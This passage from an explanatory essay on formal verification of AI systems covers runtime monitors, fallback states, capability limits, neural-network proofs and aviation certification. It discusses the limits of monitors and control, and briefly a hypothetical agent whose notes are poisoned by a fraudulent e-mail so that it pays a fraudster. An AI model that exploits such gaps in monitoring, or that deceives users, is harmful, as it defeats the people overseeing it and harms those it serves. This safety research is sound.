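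A monitor may also need the same kind of component it is meant to guard against. Bloomfield and Rushby want simpler, well-tested systems to monitor AI components, but they acknowledge that in many applications the monitor can't perceive its surroundings without AI. If the monitor uses the same image classifier as a robot, it will miss the glass door that the robot misses. They recommend layering several different methods of perception, which improves safety only to the extent that the methods don't all fail on the same things.

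### When there is no safe state

Dennis leaves open what the system must do once a monitor has found that φ is false, but mentions recording the event, handing over to a person, and entering a fail-safe mode. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a train, which can usually fail safely by stopping. The simplex architecture in HACMS also relied on a safe fallback, and Klein told Muehlhauser that this solution "doesn't work for everything".

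In the same interview, Muehlhauser quoted a 1999 paper by Levitt, who argued that robots in homes and on roads will meet unexpected events so often that halting each time will be impractical and even unsafe. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and a surgical robot can't simply stop while closing an artery. For some systems, whether an action is safe depends on the same circumstances that the monitor has just found to differ from those in φ.

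Even when a safe state exists, reaching it depends on assumptions. If the floor is wet and the delivery robot can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 5 metres to stop instead of 3, so its fallback fails in the conditions that make it necessary.

### Can anyone verify unexpected behaviour?

With a learned agent, people may be unsure what the system itself will do, as well as what will happen in the world around it. Klein told Muehlhauser that if a system can have truly unexpected behaviour, "then by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". People would have to deal with it more as they deal with other people than with machines. He made an exception for systems whose reasoning is provably sound, if someone can work out what those systems would conclude in the situations they are likely to meet.

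Klein's own kernel, seL4, shows that the argument is too general. Nobody knows what an untrusted program on seL4 will do, but Klein wrote on the seL4 mailing list that the integrity theorem constrains the program's effects without anyone having to know its code. *seL4 Enforces Integrity* adds that the theorem is useful for verifying other programs, because verifiers can use it to determine which parts of the system will stay the same.

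The argument can be repaired. Let E be the set of everything that an agent could do through its interface.

- If everything in E satisfies ψ, then ψ holds for every agent, and nobody needs to predict which behaviour this one will choose.
- If something in E violates ψ, a proof has to show that this particular agent never does it. That requires knowledge of the agent, and Klein is right that nobody can have a proof without it.

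People already rely on both enforced limits and trust when dealing with each other. A bank can stop a clerk from transferring more than her limit without predicting what she will do, but it has to trust her to give honest advice.

The table applies the test to an agent that answers a company's e-mail.

| Requirement | Does everything in E satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The agent sends at most 20 e-mails a day | Yes, if a filter blocks the rest |
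| It never changes the payroll files | Yes, if it has no capability to write to them |
| It never learns what is in the payroll files | Only if E has no hidden channels, such as timing leaks |
| It never deceives a customer | No, because some of the e-mails it could write are deceptive |

Designers can move a requirement from the second case to the first by making E smaller. If the agent can only choose among ten prewritten replies, a person can check all ten. But customers ask questions that nobody anticipated, and an agent that can answer them in its own words can also write almost anything else. Proving that such an agent never deceives anyone would require a definition of deception and a theorem about how the agent chooses its words.

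## What has been proved about trained networks

To prove that an agent never writes a deceptive e-mail, researchers would need a theorem about the network that chooses its words. People sometimes assume that such theorems are impossible because networks, unlike ordinary programs, have no fixed code. This is wrong for a frozen network. Each of its units multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the results to a constant, and applies a simple function. The most common choice is relu, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If v is the list of numbers coming out of one layer, the next layer computes

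relu(Wv + b),

where W and b contain the weights and constants. This definition is much simpler than that of C, with its 191 kinds of undefined behaviour. A chatbot that picks words partly at random is no exception, since a prover can treat the random numbers as another input. The main complication is that computers round, so a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the program that actually runs.

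Slides on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a planned SAE International and EUROCAE standard for machine learning in aircraft, likewise treat a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect.

Trained networks aren't designed for proof. seL4's developers could explain why the scheduler had a queue for each priority and what had to be true of those queues. Nobody chose a purpose for a network's units, so nobody can supply the invariants. According to the slides, certification faces a similar problem, because it normally requires engineers to trace each piece of code to something the aircraft needs, and they can't do this for individual weights.

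Testers also lose a useful tool, code coverage, which measures how much of a program's code the tests have run. At Airbus, testers could discover a special mode that no requirement mentioned by seeing that no test had run its code. In a network, every unit takes part in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

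### Two units and their range

Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

As x goes from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1. Its true range is [0, 1]. Plain interval analysis, as used on ordinary code, gives a different answer:

1. relu(x) lies in [0, 2].
2. x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], so relu(x − 1) lies in [0, 1].
3. The difference lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2].

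This range is correct but three times as wide as it needs to be. It includes the case where relu(x) is 0 and relu(x − 1) is 1, which would require x to be both 0 and 2.

A solver can find the true range by splitting the problem at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, and writing each unit's value as a formula in x:

- If x ≤ 1, then y = x − 0 = x, which lies in [0, 1].
- If x ≥ 1, then y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

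The split wouldn't be enough without the formulas. With intervals alone, the second case would give [1, 2] − [0, 1] = [0, 2].

Each additional unit can be on or off, so it can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

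*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how to postpone splitting by enclosing each unit between two straight lines. For x between 0 and 2, relu(x − 1) is at least x − 1 and at most x/2. So y = x − relu(x − 1) is at most x − (x − 1) = 1 and at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. These bounds give the exact range of y, 0 to 1, without a split. In larger networks, the bounds are usually wider than the true range, and the solver may still have to split.

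### Forty-five networks for collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tried their solver on ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. ACAS Xu advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, possibly too much for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

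Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

The table shows seven of the ten requirements that Katz and colleagues checked.

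| Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
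| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The proofs for the first requirement took about 110 hours of computing, but people didn't have to find any invariants. Where a requirement was false, the solver produced an input that violated it. The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, so the fault was in the requirement. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table. There had already been signs of it in simulations, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

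The specifications could be short because every input is a physical quantity and every output is a named manoeuvre. An engineer can define "directly ahead" with a few inequalities on distances and angles, but can't define "a pedestrian ahead" that way using pixels. The researchers who trained the networks also had a table that defined the right answers.

However, meeting the ten requirements doesn't guarantee that the networks prevent collisions. The ACAS X theorem of Jeannin and colleagues described how two aircraft move while the system gives one piece of advice after another. The requirements on the networks cover only a single piece of advice, not what happens next. Unlike proofs checked by Isabelle or Rocq, these proofs also depend on rounded arithmetic, which the solver used for speed. Katz and colleagues tracked the rounding errors and corrected them when they grew too large, but they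 acknowledge that this does not guarantee correct results.

### Proofs around a single picture

Katz and colleagues also asked whether small changes to an input could alter the advice. At one of the five inputs they chose, they proved that changing each number by up to 0.025 could not alter it, but they found a change of at most 0.05 that did.

The requirement researchers study most is called local robustness. For an image x₀ that a network labels correctly, ψ requires the network to give the same label to every image whose pixel values differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. Writing ψ does not require a formal definition of a label such as "cat", because a person has already labelled x₀.

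Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for a network that sorts small colour photographs into 100 classes. The photographs come from CIFAR-100, a standard collection, and each has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. If each value has 256 possible levels and ε allows it to move by one level, one theorem covers up to 3³⁰⁷² images, or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, far more than anyone could test. But there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of this size. If the original photograph x₀ shows a cat, the theorem almost certainly doesn't cover a second photograph of the same cat taken a moment later.

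Depth can be a greater obstacle to such proofs than the number of weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also calculated bounds for a network with about a billion weights but only one hidden layer, to measure memory use. In one experiment, they divided the work between two processors, which forced them to use plain intervals for some of the layers. They compared the resulting bounds with those from a single processor for three networks that recognize handwritten digits. The difference was negligible for the shallowest network, up to about 6 for one twice as deep, and up to 792 for one three times as deep. The loose bounds were still correct, but bounds that are off by hundreds are unlikely to prove anything useful. A different way of dividing the work avoided the problem but saved less memory.

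### A transformer that finds the largest number

Language models are transformers, networks that process a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A step called attention gives each token a weight and combines information from the tokens in proportion to these weights. The network computes the weights from the text using multiplications and exponentials, so a solver can't divide the calculation into linear pieces as it can with relu.

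In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved theorems about very small transformers. They trained 151 of them to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer and 8,320 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate a network is by trying them all. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that might still work for larger networks.

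They first worked out how the networks solve the task, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, and the network then copies the number with the most weight. For the input 3, 7, 40, 41, the number 41 gets about 77% of the weight and 40 gets nearly all the rest. The input 40, 40, 40, 41 is harder because the three 40s together get 47%.

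Some of the proofs use this explanation to avoid trying every input. One examines only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses the results to put an upper limit on the errors for all other sequences.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat attention and copying separately, and check sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
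| Use more of the explanation and check fewer combinations | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation doesn't capture small, noise-like irregularities in the weights, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key obstacle. A prover who doesn't know how these irregularities combine has to assume the worst case. For instance, if 100 errors of 0.1 each have random signs, their sum is typically about 1, but a proof has to allow for 10. With more layers, these allowances can grow until the theorem guarantees nothing.

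The theorems also concern average accuracy when every sequence is equally likely. A network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% could be wrong on nearly one input in twenty, and the proof doesn't identify which ones.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how these proofs can also test whether researchers have understood a network. A faithful explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound. This test may be more useful than the guarantees the proofs provide.

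### How far this is from a language model

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, about 21 million times as many as the networks Gross and colleagues studied. It accepts up to 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows roughly 10⁹⁶²⁸ different inputs.

| Network | Size | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 weights, 5 inputs | Certain advice in certain regions |
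| Transformers of Gross and colleagues | 8,320 weights, 4 inputs | A minimum average accuracy |
| CIFAR-100 network | 3,072 inputs | The same label for all images close to a given one |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion weights, up to 2,048 tokens | Useful answers that don't mislead anyone |

The last requirement would remain undefined however fast solvers became. A developer could still try to prove something narrower, such as that a language model never repeats a particular password from its training data. This property is easy to state, but a proof would have to cover every text the model could receive.

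Researchers are working on the mathematics of attention, where better bounds would help with robustness proofs. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) all address the verification of transformers. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) is closer to design for proof, because it covers transformers that correspond to readable programs.

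Testing is still the main method for checking large language models, according to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026). The paper relates transformers to weighted automata, simple machines that move between states as they read symbols and attach a number to each move. Computer scientists have studied these machines for decades and have many tools for analysing them. One result is a statistical method for deciding whether two such models produce the same distribution of outputs, up to a tolerance. A company might one day use something like this to check a compressed language model against the original, but the result would be statistical evidence, not a proof.

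### Components without specifications

In 2015, Russell and colleagues hoped people would verify agents by proving theorems about separate modules and combining them. Many learned systems are instead trained end to end, with all the weights adjusted together to improve a single score.

The layers of such a network are formally components, because each works only on the output of the one before. But combining theorems about them can give loose bounds, as the network with two units shows. The narrowest possible ranges are [0, 2] for relu(x) and [0, 1] for relu(x − 1), yet together they imply only that y lies in [−1, 2]. y never exceeds 1 because the two units rise together, a relationship that their separate ranges don't capture. In a layer with thousands of units, nobody knows which of these relationships matter.

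End-to-end training can also change what passes between modules that people did design. Suppose a car's perception module is meant to report the distance d to an obstacle, and its output is w₁d. The braking module multiplies this output by w₂ and brakes if the result is below 30 metres. If engineers train the two together and score only the braking, any weights with w₁w₂ = 1 get a perfect score, including w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, which make the perception module report twice the actual distance.

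A car with these weights brakes at the right time, but its perception module reports 60 metres when the obstacle is 30 metres away, so nobody could prove that the module reports distances correctly. If an engineer replaced the braking module with a verified one that treated the reported distances as accurate, the car would not brake until it was 15 metres from the obstacle. Training the perception module separately on measured distances would prevent this, but developers would then have to decide what information the modules should exchange, a decision they don't have to make with end-to-end training.

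ACAS Xu is evidence for the 2015 hope. People could write requirements for its networks because they had one well-defined job, which was to reproduce a table calculated from an explicit model. Gross and colleagues found something like components after training, when they separated attention from copying, but the network had only one layer and the resulting guarantee was somewhat weaker.

The 2017 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* noted that engineers had theories for designing digital circuits out of components but none yet for AI-based systems. In an agent built around a language model, the parts best suited to this component-based approach are ordinary software, such as the kernel, the filters and the access rules. Theorems about those parts can be combined. The model itself can contribute very little to the combined proof, perhaps only a limit on the length of its answers.

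### Retraining, memory and learning in service

A proof about a frozen network applies to one set of weights. Suppose that retraining changes the network with two units only slightly, to

y = relu(x) − 0.9 relu(x − 1).

For x up to 1, y is unchanged, but at x = 2 it is now 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, so the theorem that y never exceeds 1 no longer holds. Programmers who change seL4 can see which invariants the change might break, but network developers have no list of invariants. If the developers of ACAS Xu retrain a network to correct one piece of advice, they have to check all the other requirements again.

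Repeating a proof for each new version of a network is less of a burden than it would be for seL4, because a solver produces the proof automatically. If a proof takes a few hours of computing, developers can rerun it every time the network changes.

Gross and colleagues also found that an explanation of a network can still hold after the network is retrained. The same method of proof worked for all 151 of their networks, even though these started from different random weights and ended with different ones. For the proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average, the standard deviation of the guarantee across the networks was less than one percentage point. All the networks were tiny and learned the same task, so it isn't clear whether the same would be true of larger ones.

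Freezing the weights doesn't freeze an agent's behaviour if the agent has a memory. Let x be what the agent observes, m its stored notes, a its action and m′ its updated notes. The network then computes

(a, m′) = f(x, m),

and a theorem about a month of work must cover all the notes that the agent could have written by then. Suppose an agent that pays suppliers keeps their bank details in its notes. If it records a false account number from a fraudulent e-mail in March, it may pay the fraudster in June, when nothing in its new messages looks wrong. To rule this out, a prover needs an invariant about the notes, for instance that every account number matches the company's register. Ordinary code can enforce this one by checking each number before saving it. But if the notes are free text that the agent writes for itself, it is hard to say what the invariant should be.

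Tools also enlarge the problem, because whatever a search engine or other program returns becomes part of the agent's input. φ therefore has to state what these tools may return. If a supplier replaces a tool with a new version, φ can become false even though the agent's weights have not changed.

An agent that goes on learning also changes its weights, w:

(a, m′, w′) = f(x, m, w).

A theorem about an agent that keeps learning has to cover every set of weights that its experience could produce. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* suggests either writing the original proof to allow for future changes or verifying the system again as it changes. An agent that has to wait for a solver before using what it has learned may learn too slowly to be useful.

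For simple requirements, designers can still rely on a fixed filter on the network's output, because a proof about the filter holds no matter how the weights change.

### What aviation rules allow

Aviation authorities have so far dealt with changes in AI systems mainly by forbidding such changes in service. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compare the European and American approaches. The FAA limits its first approvals to "learned" AI, which stays the same after deployment, and excludes "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, initially accepts only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) completed before the system enters service.

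EASA also does not yet accept machine learning in the most critical aviation software, levels A and B. The levels run from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The FAA prefers to start with low-risk uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues give the example of a small level D network from Collins that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who decide whether to follow the advice. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets the rules.

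The joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is still a draft. The 2025 version covers only supervised learning completed before deployment, up to level C. The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from a first ballot, but EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, is due in June 2027.

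EASA's rules are also still proposals. In November 2025 it published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA proposed a new issue of its AI guidance, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning and operations in which no human user is present. Neither addition means that systems would keep learning in service, since developers can train a system by reinforcement in a simulator and freeze it before its first flight.

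A model still needs checking after it is frozen. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that if a company changes the hardware or software an approved model runs on, EASA expects the company to work out which evidence it must produce again. Similarly, a proof of seL4 for one processor doesn't automatically cover another.

Katz and colleagues needed only the weights of the ACAS Xu networks for their proofs. So proofs are an exception to EASA's (2026) statement, in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. Where nobody can prove the requirement, though, data quality and tests on new examples are most of the available evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is also exploring formal methods for neural networks as one way to satisfy its rules, along with monitors that check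 a system while it runs.
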